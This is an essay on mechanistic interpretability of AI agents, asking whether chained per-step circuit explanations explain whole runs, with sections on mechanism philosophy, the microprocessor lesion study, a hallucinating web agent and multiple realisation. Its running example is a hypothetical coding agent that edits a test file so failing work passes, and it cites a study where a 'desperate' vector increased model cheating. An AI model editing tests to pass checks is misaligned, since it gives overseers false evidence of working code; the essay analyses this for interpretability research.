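The third premise seems easy to establish for a coding agent. The scaffold and test runner are ordinary software, so an engineer can read the code that turns an action into the next context. The engineer could even take each observation as given and say only that the test runner printed "10.12" at this point.

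But to explain the run, we need to know how the environment responds to actions in general, including ones the agent never took, as well as what the environment did. The edit at step thirty-one ended the run because the test runner would accept the changed file, and the earlier repairs failed because the other two tests would break. In the notation of the agent loop, the chain must include the rules *f* and *g* as well as the values they gave. When the agent works with a person, those rules include the person's habits, which nobody will explain with circuits, so parts of the chain will have to use ordinary psychological language. This does not refute the chaining thesis, which always allowed facts about the environment.

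The boundary between model and system raises a different problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as explaining the network alone, and they write that "though models may think, only systems behave". They warn that a feature inside the model may be "simply a pointer" to a process spread over the rest of the system. Suppose the coding agent keeps a plan in a notes file. At each step, a circuit might only look up the next line of the plan and copy it. The explanation of each step would be correct but would tell us little, because the plan itself would be in the file. The chain includes the file, so it leaves nothing out, but we would have to look across many steps to see what that circuit was for.

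### Gap-free chains

A character in David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* thinks that explaining every step explains the whole. If someone had told us the cause of each of twenty particles, he says, it would be unreasonable to then ask for the cause of all twenty.

A more detailed view from the philosophy of biology also favours the chaining thesis. In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of their examples is the channel that lets sodium into a nerve cell. A spreading electrical change repels the positive charges on a spiral section of the channel. The spiral rotates and opens a pore, another part of the protein folds into the pore so that only sodium fits, and sodium flows in and changes the cell's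 voltage. Once we know these steps, we have explained how the voltage changed.

"Thinking about Mechanisms" requires "productive continuity" between the stages of a mechanism. In a diagram that reads A → B → C, the arrows stand for the activities that explain how one stage leads to the next. If nobody can name the activity for an arrow, the description has a gap, and the paper calls it a sketch. The biochemist Paul Zamecnik's 1953 diagram of how cells make proteins was a sketch in this sense. It traced the supply of energy and amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, to the place of assembly, but it had no step that put the amino acids in order. By this standard, existing accounts of why agents do what they do are also sketches, and the finished description would be a full chain of circuits, scaffold rules and environmental responses.

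The chain does not fit this definition perfectly, however, because the definition requires mechanisms to be regular, meaning that they work in the same way, always or for the most part, under the same conditions. A single trajectory, with its particular random draws, happens only once. The agent loop recurs, and perhaps a tendency to edit tests after many failures does too, but we cannot tell from the chain for one run which of its links would recur in the next.

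The definition also requires organisation, and the fourth premise needs revising on this point. Bechtel (2011), in *Mechanism and Biological Explanation*, argues that a basic account of sequential operations cannot explain how living things maintain themselves. Living things depend on cycles, in which the result of a late operation feeds back into an early one, and these cycles can behave in ways that are hard to foresee from a list of the parts. Researchers therefore have to take a mechanism apart and put it back together, often in a computer model, to find out what it does.

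An agent loop is a cycle. Chaining unrolls it into a sequence in which the output of step twelve is the input to step thirteen, and so on. The sequence is accurate, but it doesn't show what the loop would do if something disrupted it. We can repair the premise that explaining each step explains the whole trajectory by adding that one must also explain how the steps are organised. This seems right, and a defender of chaining can accept it, since the scaffold's code already specifies much of the organisation. But the explanation then includes a fact about the loop as a whole, which no circuit explanation of a single step provides.

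### Deciding what belongs to the mechanism

Suppose researchers find a circuit that is active whenever the coding agent opens a test file. The circuit might be part of what leads the agent to edit tests, or it might be unrelated to the edits. Craver's book *Explaining the Brain* (2007) proposed a criterion for such cases, called mutual manipulability. As *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarizes it, a component belongs to the mechanism for an activity if it is part of the thing that performs the activity and changing either the component or the activity can change the other.

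*Top-down causation without top-down causes* (Craver and Bechtel, 2007) describes how neuroscientists already do this. They damage or stimulate a brain region and observe the effect on the person's behaviour. They also give the person a task and use a scanner to see which regions respond. For the agent, researchers would suppress the circuit and count how many runs still end in an edited test. Then they would set up runs with and without such edits and compare the circuit's activity.

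The emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 come close to meeting both halves of the criterion. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating, and the "desperate" signal spiked when the model considered cheating. But the second half also shows a weakness in the criterion, because researchers can't change the cheating by itself. They change the task, which may then affect the signal and the cheating separately. The philosophers Baumgartner and Casini objected in 2017 that this problem is unavoidable, because the activity of the whole includes the activity of the part. An ideal intervention would have to manipulate one independently of the other, which they argued is impossible.

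*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* responds by keeping the two kinds of experiment as evidence but changing what they are evidence for. On this account, something is a component if it has "causal betweenness", which roughly means that it lies on the causal path from the start of the phenomenon to its end. This suits the chaining thesis well, because the circuits at each step lie between the developer's request and the edited test. However, the error messages, any notes the agent has left for itself, and the scaffold's rule for dropping old text also lie on that path. The mechanism behind a trajectory therefore extends well outside the network by the mechanists' own criterion.

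### Looking down, around and up

Bechtel advised psychologists to look "down, around and up". *The visual Brain in Context*, a commentary on that advice, explains the three directions using research on vision. Looking down means studying the parts of the brain and what they do, looking around means studying how those parts are connected, and looking up means studying the environment. Looking around matters because parts that seem separate may not be. In the parchment-skin illusion, people's skin feels different when they rub their hands together and hear the sound with its high frequencies boosted. Someone who studied only touch could not explain the change.

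Williams and colleagues give the same advice to interpretability researchers. A researcher studying the coding agent would look down at its circuits, around at how test results return to the context, and up at the repository and the developer's request. The chaining thesis already includes the environment, so it is compatible with all of this.

However, studying only a system's parts will not reveal everything that other approaches do. *Decomposing, Recomposing, and Situating Circadian Mechanisms* makes this point about the body's daily clock. Some of the clock's important operations connect the animal to light and temperature, and biologists discovered them with other tools, not by studying genes and proteins inside the clock cells. Similarly, a researcher who examined only an agent's forward passes might never think to ask whether it behaves differently when the test runner is slow.

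*"Looking Up" and "Looking Down"* argues that facts about a mechanism's internal make-up and facts about its surroundings belong to different types of explanation, and that mechanistic explanation cannot supply both at once. If this is correct, the chain combines two explanations, one citing circuits and the other citing the environment. That would count against calling it a single mechanistic explanation, but it would be a weaker objection to the claim that someone who had both explanations would understand the run.

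### Mechanism without a single level

The mechanists quoted here don't hold that a mechanist must favor circuit explanations and treat goals as loose talk. Machamer and colleagues arrange mechanisms in levels of parts and wholes, and each field stops at whatever level it can treat as unproblematic. They call this "bottoming out", and note that molecular biologists in 1999 did not usually go down to quantum physics. An interpretability researcher who stops at features and leaves the logic gates to engineers is doing the same.

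Craver and Bechtel go further and assume that there are higher-level causes. A mechanism can affect things, and be affected by them, in ways that none of its parts can alone. They cite engineers, who build devices with new abilities by rearranging old parts. A coding agent, for instance, can repair a program, which none of its attention heads can do. But they also assume that lower-level mechanisms fully explain every higher-level cause, so the whole does not have to act on its own parts.

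Craver and Bechtel treat apparent cases of a whole acting on its own parts as a combination of two ordinary relations, causation and constitution. Suppose the developer tells the agent to stop fixing the test and write documentation, and the circuits that had been comparing expected and actual totals become inactive. On Craver and Bechtel's account, the developer's message caused a change in what the agent was doing, and the change in the circuits is part of that change rather than an effect of it. If "the agent's goal" refers to some organised activity of the model, scaffold and context, a mechanist can accept that the agent has a goal and that the goal affects the repository, while insisting that circuits and their organisation explain the goal.

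A mechanist about agents can reject the chaining thesis. Mechanists hold that organised parts explain whatever an agent does, and the chaining thesis adds that explanations of single steps, placed in order, are enough to explain a whole run. A mechanist could instead think that the explanation of a run should begin with the agent's goal and work down to the circuits.

### One wrong link in a hundred

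Explanations of single steps will sometimes be wrong, and a long chain has many steps. Let *p* be the probability that the explanation of a step is right. If errors at different steps are independent, and if a single error ruins the chain, the probability that a chain of *n* steps is right is

pⁿ

If each explanation is 99% reliable (*p* = 0.99), a chain of 200 steps (*n* = 200) has about a 13% chance of being entirely correct. For the coding agent's thirty-one steps, the chance would be about 73%. To keep a 90% chance over 200 steps, each explanation would have to be about 99.95% reliable. These figures depend on what counts as a step. If the 99% applies to each forward pass and each action takes forty tokens, 200 actions require 8,000 passes, and the chance of a fully correct chain is practically zero.

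Researchers have already met a similar problem within a single forward pass. "Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" identifies "compounding structureless errors" as a key obstacle. The researchers' interpretation of the network left small errors with no pattern that they could describe briefly. Because they wanted a guarantee, they had to allow for the worst way these errors could combine. They suggest that future work might settle for showing what happens in typical cases.

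The calculation also overstates the problem for a researcher explaining a run that has already happened. It applies to a researcher who uses circuit explanations to predict the whole run from the developer's request, because a wrong prediction at step twelve gives step thirteen the wrong context, and everything after it may be wrong too. A researcher explaining a finished run has the true context at every step, so a mistake about step twelve doesn't affect the explanation of step thirteen. If each link is 99% reliable, this researcher should expect about two wrong links in 200. Those may not matter if they concern how the agent formatted a command, but they could matter a great deal if one concerns the decision to open the test file.

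Errors at different steps need not be independent. If the same circuit was the most important one at all 200 steps, and researchers were 99% sure they understood it, they would still have a 99% chance of being right about all the steps and a 1% chance of being wrong about all of them.

Feedback from the environment can cancel errors in a prediction or amplify them. Suppose a researcher wrongly predicts which repair the agent will try. If the predicted repair would also break other tests and lead the agent to undo it, the predicted run rejoins the real one. If feedback cancelled nine in ten such errors, the rate of lasting errors would fall from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of a sound prediction over 200 steps would rise from 13% to 82%. But an early mistake could lead the predicted run into a part of the program that the agent never saw, where the researcher's explanations are less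 reliable. If this doubled the average error rate to 2%, the chance would fall to about 2%. We can't determine whether feedback will cancel or amplify errors from the average reliability per step, because that depends on whether the loop is stable.

### Describing each circuit once

The coding agent keeps running tests, reading errors and looking for functions, and the model presumably relies largely on the same circuits each time. A defender of chaining can therefore describe each circuit once and list the steps at which the model used it, instead of writing 200 separate explanations.

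Machamer and colleagues use the term "mechanism schema" for an abstract description of a mechanism with places for the details. One example is DNA → RNA → protein, James Watson's diagram of how cells make proteins. It leaves out the sequence of any particular gene, but a biologist who fills in a sequence can predict the order of amino acids in the protein. Machamer and colleagues also distinguish how abstract a schema is from how widely it applies. The schema for some viruses, RNA → DNA → RNA → protein, is just as abstract but covers far fewer cases. Similarly, a compact description of an agent's circuit would still need tests to show how many of the agent's steps it covers.

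Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, show why such general knowledge is more useful than many separate explanations. They discuss CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights important parts of an image would have correctly pointed to the label, but it would not have explained why CLIP relied on it. Researchers also found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the error easy to explain and to predict for other labels. Kästner and Crook argue that even many results from such highlighting methods are not enough to infer how a system works as a whole. They extend this criticism to methods that describe a whole model rather than a single output, and they recommend mechanistic research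 instead. But a chain of circuits would have the same fault if the researchers building it treated every step as a new case.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a way to measure what general knowledge adds. They call it co-explanation. If x₁ to xₙ are the observations and E is the explanation, it is

CoEx(E) = log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / ( P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E) ) ]

The value is positive when E makes the observations more likely to occur together than their separate probabilities under E would suggest. Suppose we think it equally likely that the coding agent's weights make it edit tests in nine runs out of ten or in one run out of ten. Each run alone then has a 50% chance of ending in an edit. If the runs had nothing in common, the chance of edits in both of two runs would be 25%. Because both runs use the same weights, the chance is (0.9² + 0.1²)/2, or 41%. This favours the defender of chaining,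 who can attribute the higher chance to the circuits the runs share. However, a circuit acts within one forward pass, so to get from a circuit to "nine runs out of ten" we also need to know which contexts the loop tends to produce.

The defender can then say that goals and policies are just convenient summaries of such facts. Biologists use "transcription" for the many chemical events by which a cell copies DNA into RNA. Machamer and colleagues observe that such terms compactly capture much of the underlying mechanism. Nobody thinks that transcription is something extra beyond the chemistry. Similarly, "It repaired the code while repairs looked promising, then changed the test" could be shorthand, with each phrase standing for a set of circuits and contexts.

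The evidence that best supports this argument comes from small game-playing networks. In a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, researchers have found where it represents its planned moves, traced how it builds the plan, and changed those representations to make it carry out a different plan.

Whether the shorthand would work for the coding agent depends on what a word like "promising" refers to. If one circuit tracks how well the repairs are going, and the agent turns to the test file when that circuit's signal drops, then "promising" abbreviates something already in a chain of circuits. But repairs might stop looking promising in one run because the same error has come back four times, in another because the scaffold has dropped the notes on what the agent tried, and in a third because the documentation describes the rounding as correct. If the circuits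 involved have nothing in common, someone who had all the chains would have a list of different ways of giving up, and no single chain would show that they belong together.

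## Component-level methods tried on systems that act

The argument for chaining depends on researchers being able to find a correct circuit explanation for each step. Two studies have tried component-level methods on systems that keep acting. One applied standard neuroscience methods to a computer chip running video games, and the other applied mechanistic interpretability methods to a language model browsing the web. Both groups of researchers could record every internal signal and change any part, which nobody can do with a human brain, but both explained much less than they wanted to.

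### Damaging a chip one transistor at a time

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Engineers already know how it works, so Jonas and Kording could check what their methods found. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, which allowed every transistor and wire to be simulated. The simulated chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for ten seconds each, and these games served as its behaviours.

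Computer science students learn how such a chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and reads the next one. An instruction might be to add two numbers held in small stores called registers. The part that adds them contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A good method should lead a researcher from the transistors to something like this description.

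Neuroscientists study lesions, which are damage to parts of a brain, to find out which abilities depend on which parts. Jonas and Kording lesioned each transistor in turn by holding its input high, which left it permanently on. They then checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
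| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

Removing any one of 186 transistors stopped only one of the games. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong because only that game fails without it. The transistors belong to adders and other simple devices that any program can use, and one game happened to need a particular transistor while starting up. The result probably wouldn't carry over to a fourth game. Donkey Kong differs from Space Invaders in its program, which the processor reads from memory, so no lesion to the processor could have found the difference. Someone who lesions a language model to learn why an agent edits a test file could likewise miss part of the reason, which may be in the context or the scaffold.

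### Tuning, rhythms and a clock

The other methods also returned results that looked meaningful. Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by what makes it fire, so Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, but none of the five they plotted is directly involved in setting the brightness of a pixel. As with probes, the correlation did not establish a causal role.

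When they averaged the activity over regions of the chip, they found rhythms that differed from place to place and resembled recordings from real brains. In the chip, these rhythms are by-products of the computation. They also tested for Granger causality, in which the past of one signal, X, improves predictions of another, Y, made from Y's own past. The test correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of arithmetic. But it also showed a connection between two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

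Finally, they compressed the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern followed the chip's clock, and another followed its switching between reading and writing memory. Both findings are correct, but someone who had only these would not know that the chip fetches, decodes and executes instructions.

### Was there a circuit to find?

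Defenders of chaining can reasonably reply to this study that the explanation the methods missed is itself a circuit explanation. Engineers explain the chip by its registers, adders and gates and how these connect. The study therefore shows that some popular methods are bad at finding circuits, but it gives no reason to think that circuits explain badly once found.

Jonas and Kording similarly think neuroscientists could understand a processor, though not with the approaches they were using. They suggest that lesions would be more informative if the researcher also controlled which code the chip was running, because only one kind of computation would then be involved. They also suggest that better theory would help, since anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), researchers can study a neural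 network by splitting it into components and then asking what each one does, or by proposing a concept that the network might use and looking for components that match it. Most of the work on the chip took the first approach, while looking for an adder is an example of the second.

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* points out that damage in one place changes activity across a connected network, so even a complete set of single lesions may be misleading. For example, if either of two parts can do a job, removing either one alone has no effect, so both look useless. Researchers could lesion parts in combination, but the chip has about 6.2 million pairs of transistors and far more groups of three.

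The chip example still gives some support to the higher-level thesis. The simulation contained every transistor state in order, each leading to the next, so it was a chain without gaps. Yet understanding it requires a description that ignores most of what individual transistors do. A programmer who wanted to know why a barrel rolls down a ramp in Donkey Kong would read the game's program, not the circuit diagram. A defender of chaining can include the program in the chain, because the chip reads it from memory one instruction at a time, but must then explain how a list of executed instructions becomes an understanding of the game.

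### Electric fish and the order of research

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, doubt that more data or better analysis would have rescued the microprocessor study. They object that the chip ran for ten seconds without any input from a player, which they don't count as behaviour. (It also makes the chip a poor stand-in for an agent, whose actions change what it reads next.) Even a recording of a full game would contain endless patterns, with no reason to pick one over another. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would start with what happens during play: the shapes and positions on the screen, the score, and the response to the joystick, before asking how the chip produces each of these.

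Krakauer and colleagues argue that research on behaviour is "epistemologically prior" to research on neurons. Neuroscientists should first work out what an animal is doing and which processes this requires, then look for those processes in the brain. In their view, manipulating neurons tests causes, but understanding comes from studying behaviour. They also object to filler verbs, as in "this circuit underlies that behaviour", which often means only that changing the circuit changed the behaviour. Interpretability researchers could easily make the same mistake. For example, "the 'desperate' vector mediates cheating" adds nothing to the finding that the model cheats more when someone adds the vector.

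The most instructive example from Krakauer and colleagues is the weakly electric fish, which finds objects in the dark by sensing distortions in the oscillating electric field it produces. If two fish produce fields at the same frequency, the fields interfere, so each fish shifts its frequency. Researchers discovered this by picking up a fish's field in a tank, altering the frequency slightly and playing it back. The biologist Walter Heiligenberg later traced the circuit behind this behaviour from sensory input to motor output. Krakauer and colleagues call the result perhaps the most complete understanding of any vertebrate circuit.

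For years afterwards, researchers usually studied these fish by distorting the field over the whole body. But a fish treats that kind of distortion as a signal from another fish, whereas prey distorts the field only in one small area. Researchers did not fully appreciate this until they had filmed fish hunting, tracked them in three dimensions and calculated the signal prey would have sent to the brain. When they then tested the same fish and the same senses with small distortions like those from prey, they found a filtering system in the hindbrain that handles these differently from whole-body distortions.

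A defender of chaining can accept all of this as advice about the order of research. Careful study of hunting led researchers to a hindbrain filter, which is a circuit. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed that an animal might use delay lines and cells that detect coincidences to locate a sound from the difference in its arrival time at the two ears. Much of this scheme was later found in the brains of barn owls. In both cases, researchers used behaviour or theory to decide where to look, and the explanation they reached was still about parts. Krakauer and colleagues would answer that the hindbrain finding makes sense only in terms such as "prey" and "signal from another fish", which come from the study of behaviour. This is reasonable, but the chaining thesis already allows facts about the environment, and a defender could count what prey does to an electric field among them.

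Researchers also disagree about the order. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki recommends studying the brain first and deriving psychological concepts from the findings. Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, reject this approach, though Poeppel is also one of Krakauer's co-authors. Froemke (2026), in *But What Behavior?*, questions another part of the argument, its preference for natural behaviour. Rats and humans adapt to so many surroundings that they may have no native habitat, and Froemke suggests measuring outcomes such as survival instead. A coding agent has even less of a native habitat than a rat, so anyone who applies the argument to language models, as Friedman and Duede have done, must decide which of the agent's tasks count.

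### A web agent that reaches for missing buttons

Aghzal and colleagues' web agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion weights, which is small by 2026 standards. At each step, the scaffold gave the model a list of the actions available on the current page and an instruction to choose one. The prompt also contained the task, a simplified version of the page and up to three previous steps. The researchers collected 300 runs on live websites, with 2,071 actions in total. They found that 32.6% of these actions were not on the list, and they call these hallucinated actions.

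In one run, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a car dealer. It tried to type into a search box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword". The list contained no such box, but the agent could have clicked a link called "Shop".

To see how the model arrives at such an action, Aghzal and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into the word they would produce if the network stopped there. In hallucinated cases, the later layers converged on general labels such as "Search", "Find" or "Explore". The Chinese word for "search" often appeared at layer 24, before the English one. In valid cases, the same layers converged on text from the page. The researchers infer that the model has committed to a strategy, such as searching, that the page doesn't support. This roughly explains the failure in terms of a strategy, but they wanted to find the mechanism behind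 it.

### Looking for the parts responsible

They began much as Jonas and Kording had, by interfering with one component at a time. Each layer of the model contains attention heads and a feed-forward part, which processes each position in the text separately. They amplified each feed-forward part tenfold and added noise to each attention head. Some of these changes produced invalid actions, but these didn't resemble the agent's own hallucinations, which are sensible names for things that aren't there. Amplifying the feed-forward part of layer 15, for example, turned one valid label into "VA R-1000000000…". Damaging a component may therefore tell us little about how the intact model fails.

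Next, they tried to repair the hallucinations by adjusting several components together. The best of dozens of combinations tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the feed-forward parts of layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of the hallucinated actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones.

Activation patching was more informative about the input. The researchers took cases in which the model wrote "Search" and added noise to different parts of the prompt. Noise in the list of actions lowered the average probability of "Search" to 0.33, while noise in the task description left it at 0.67. Restoring the list's original activations at layer 27 recovered up to 0.36 of the probability. The list therefore matters, but a researcher who swaps the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum knows exactly what has changed. The list has many entries, and the result doesn't show which of its properties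 makes the model search.

The list wasn't always the model's source either. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element earlier in the run, so when the researchers corrupted the list, the model could still recover the element from its record of past actions. This is the same problem as with the two interchangeable parts, but here the second copy is in the context.

### Reading and steering the decision

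Methods that work with directions in the activations did much better. The researchers trained probes to tell hallucinated actions from valid ones, and no run appeared in both the training and test data. A probe at layer 18 reached an AUC of 0.80 at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen hallucinated action higher than a randomly chosen valid one, so guessing would give 0.5.

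They then used a probe to steer the model. If *w* is the list of weights in the probe and *σ* is how much each activation varies in the training data, the steering direction is:

v = −(w/σ) / ‖w/σ‖

The minus sign makes *v* point towards valid actions, and the researchers added it to the activations at several strengths. Steering worked best at layer 17, at the point where the model begins to specify a page element. It corrected 85% of hallucinated actions there and spoiled 7% of valid ones. (The reported correction rates are all multiples of 1/41, which suggests that they tried this on 41 hallucinations and corrected 35.) Doubling that strength corrected no hallucinated actions and spoiled 97% of valid ones. Steering at the end of the prompt, where the early probe can first detect the problem, corrected at most 41.5%.

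The researchers also changed the format of the list in the prompt from JSON to numbered lines. The same steering then corrected only 58% of hallucinations and still spoiled 7% of valid actions. They conclude that the direction mixes information about hallucination with information about the format. They also had no success with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into a large dictionary of features. The one they used had 131,072 features, but its makers had trained it on ordinary text, and the features that best separated hallucinated from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words.

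### What the methods take for granted

*Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, an earlier position paper by the same researchers, attributes such difficulties to assumptions that hold for short, fixed prompts but not for agents.

One of these assumptions, which they call localizability, is that a small set of components and input positions within a single step accounts for the behaviour. The weak results from attention heads and feed-forward parts count against it, and so does the way the model switches between the list and its own history. This is the most serious problem for the chaining thesis. If thousands of components each contribute a little, and different ones matter in different cases, an accurate account of one step might be almost as long as the full trace of its arithmetic. However, the steering experiment points the other way, because one direction at one position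 had a far larger effect than any group of components. The computation might be fairly simple to describe in terms of directions, even if it is complicated to describe in terms of heads and layers. A circuit explanation would still require finding what produces the direction and what reads it, and separating the direction from the format of the list.

Stationarity is the assumption that researchers can compare runs that differ in one controlled way. For an agent, each action changes the context and the environment, so the runs soon differ in many ways. Aghzal and colleagues tested this by removing the agent's chosen action from the list of actions and running the model again. They hoped for pairs of runs that differed only in whether the agent hallucinated, but the agent hallucinated in only 38% of cases and otherwise chose another valid action. At the next step, the agent chose the same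 action in the original and altered runs just 28% of the time, and 52% of all the words on the two pages it had reached appeared on both.

A defender of chaining can reply that the comparison only needs to hold for one step at a time. To explain the first step, a researcher can keep the context fixed, change one entry in the list and see what the model does. For the second step, the researcher can start again from the real context. This works for explaining individual steps, but less well for explaining why the run ended as it did, which would require comparing whole runs. Researchers could repeat each version many times and compare how often the agent completes the task, but this study compared the actions and the pages.

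The position paper also lists a closed-system assumption, that everything relevant happens inside the model. This assumption fails if, for example, a website is down for maintenance and the same computation leads to a different outcome. This is a fair criticism of methods that look only at the model, but the chaining thesis already includes facts about the environment. The later study does not list this assumption.

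### Surface-level and trajectory-level failures

The position paper also divides agents' failures into two groups. In a surface-level failure, the model writes something incorrectly. One agent left out a closing bracket when it specified which link to click. In a trajectory-level failure, the output can be well formed and sensible on its own terms, but the agent chose the wrong thing to do. Someone asked an agent for Cristiano Ronaldo's World Cup statistics from espn.com, and it searched Google and opened Wikipedia instead. This group also includes failures that build up gradually, as when an agent drifts away from its goal or persists with a plan despite evidence against it. In the invented coding example, a mistyped command would be a surface-level failure, while the edit to the test file would be a trajectory-level one because the agent carries it out without error.

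The researchers think present methods can handle many surface-level failures, even in agents, but fall short on the others. They admit some failures will fall between the two kinds. Their own case may be one of these, although they use it in the position paper to illustrate trajectory-level failure. The agent does seem to have a mistaken strategy, but each hallucination occurs at one step. The probe detects it from a single prompt, and the steering corrects it within a single action. None of the experiments follows a strategy from the step where it begins to a later step where it fails. They therefore test whether current methods can explain a single step, not whether correct explanations of every step would together explain the run.

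### The tools, the model or the whole approach

The failure is partly due to the tools. The position paper acknowledges that the researchers used only a subset of the available methods, and it doesn't rule out that others could do better. They didn't trace paths between features, as Lindsey and colleagues did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also set a demanding standard for explanation, which required both understanding a model's internals and being able to use that understanding to improve its performance. A repair rate of 8.9% is a failure by this standard, but an explanation can be correct without identifying a single component that could be changed to fix the problem.

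The position paper also acknowledges that the experiments cover only one model and one type of task. Earlier research found that even leading models invent page elements when they can only click, scroll, type and hover, so the behaviour isn't limited to small models, though the mechanism might be. A stronger model could have a cleaner internal record of what is on the page, which would make the circuit easier to find, or it could spread the same work over many more components.

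It is much harder to tell whether the study exposes a limit of circuit explanation itself. With the chip, Jonas and Kording knew the right answer and could see that their methods had missed it. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) points out that trained networks have no such answer to check against. If researchers fail to find a compact circuit for hallucinated actions, they may have overlooked it, or there may be none. Aghzal and colleagues propose agent benchmarks in which researchers know what triggered each failure, which would at least let them tell these cases apart.

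The failure to find a circuit also doesn't show that the strategy explains the behaviour. It is plausible that the agent had decided to search and the page offered no way to do so, but the study didn't test how much this explanation predicts. If it is correct, removing a search box from the list should make the agent invent one mainly on pages that offer no other way to search. The 38% of cases in which the agent hallucinated after losing its chosen action would be good cases for testing this.

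## When a higher-level cause is the better explanation

Aghzal and colleagues found no single set of components behind their web agent's invented search boxes, although the agent seemed to be deciding to search each time. If no such set exists because many different internal states amount to that decision, this would be a case of multiple realisation. Since the 1960s, philosophers have used multiple realisation to argue that a higher-level cause can be the better explanation even when a complete lower-level one is available.

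### Pegs, payments and pigeons

In a 1975 essay, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a board with two holes, a square one an inch across and a round one an inch in diameter. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one. A physicist could in principle derive this result by calculating the path of every atom, but Putnam thought this would be a terrible explanation, if it explained anything at all. It is more useful to know that the board and the peg are rigid and that the peg measures 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, from corner to corner. These facts would explain the result equally well for a peg made of different atoms.

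In *Special Sciences* (1974), Jerry Fodor extended this reasoning to whole sciences such as economics and psychology. Gresham's law in economics is that bad money drives out good. People have paid with shells, coins, banknotes and signatures on cheques, so restating the law in physical terms would take a very long list of events joined by "or". Fodor argued that even a complete list would not give us a law of physics, because the events on it have nothing in common except that they are payments.

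The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* describes two ways that different brain states can underlie the same mental state. A human and a shark can have the same hunger for fish even though their neural activity differs, and one person can keep a belief from the age of three while the brain states behind it slowly change. An agent's run is more like the second case. If the coding agent has the same aim at step three and at step thirty, the activations behind that aim will differ, because the model is reading a different context.

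A defender of chaining can grant that pegs come in many materials and still insist that the atoms of this peg explain why it got stuck. To show that the higher-level explanation is better, we need a reason why the extra detail makes an explanation worse. The philosopher Stephen Yablo offered one in 1992.

Yablo's example is a pigeon, Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red targets. Someone shows her a scarlet target, and she pecks. In Yablo's term, red is the cause "proportional" to the effect. The scarlet was enough to make her peck, but "she pecked because it was scarlet" wrongly implies that she would have ignored another shade of red. "She pecked because it was coloured" is too broad, since she ignores green.

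The philosopher James Woodward uses this idea in his interventionist account of causation, on which X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. *Proportionality* (2021), a short summary of that part of his book *Causation with a Human Face*, distinguishes two faults in causal claims. The claim about colour asserts a dependence that doesn't exist, while the claim about scarlet omits one that does, because Sophie would also have pecked at other reds. A cause is proportional if it includes all the detail that makes a difference to the effect and no other detail.

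A causal claim can be true even if it omits that other causes would have had the same effect. The philosophers Shapiro and Sober discuss a quantity Y that equals 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. It would be odd to deny that X being 3 caused Y to be 6 because 22 would have done the same. Woodward agrees, so he treats proportionality as a virtue that causal claims can have in degrees. On this view, "the agent edited the test because of these exact activations" could be true and still be a poor explanation.

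### An agent with six internal states

*Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (List and Menzies, 2009) turns the idea into a test. One property makes a difference to another if, in all relevantly similar situations, the effect is present when the cause is present and absent when the cause is absent. Suppose a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 mg or more but not at lower doses, and a patient who took 150 mg recovers. "The patient took more than 50 mg" fails the test, because people who take 100 mg stay ill. "The patient took exactly 150 mg" fails too, because people who take 200 mg recover. "The patient took at least 150 mg" passes, because people recover at those doses and stay ill at lower ones.

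Suppose an agent in a maze with two exits, A and B, starts in one of six equally likely internal states. States 1, 2 and 3 send it to A, and states 4, 5 and 6 send it to B. In one run, the agent started in state 1 and left by exit A. If we take "its goal was A" to mean that it was in state 1, 2 or 3, then its goal was a difference-maker, because without that goal it would have gone to B. Being in state 1 was not a difference-maker, because two of the five other states would also have sent it to A.

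Because proportionality comes in degrees, we can also put a number on each explanation. A simple measure is the chance of reaching A if the explanation holds, minus the chance if it doesn't:

| Proposed cause | Chance of A if it holds | Chance of A if it doesn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 100% | 40% | 60 points |
| State 1 or 2 | 100% | 25% | 75 points |
| State 1, 2 or 3 ("its goal was A") | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
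| Any state from 1 to 4 | 75% | 0% | 75 points |
| Any state from 1 to 5 | 60% | 0% | 60 points |

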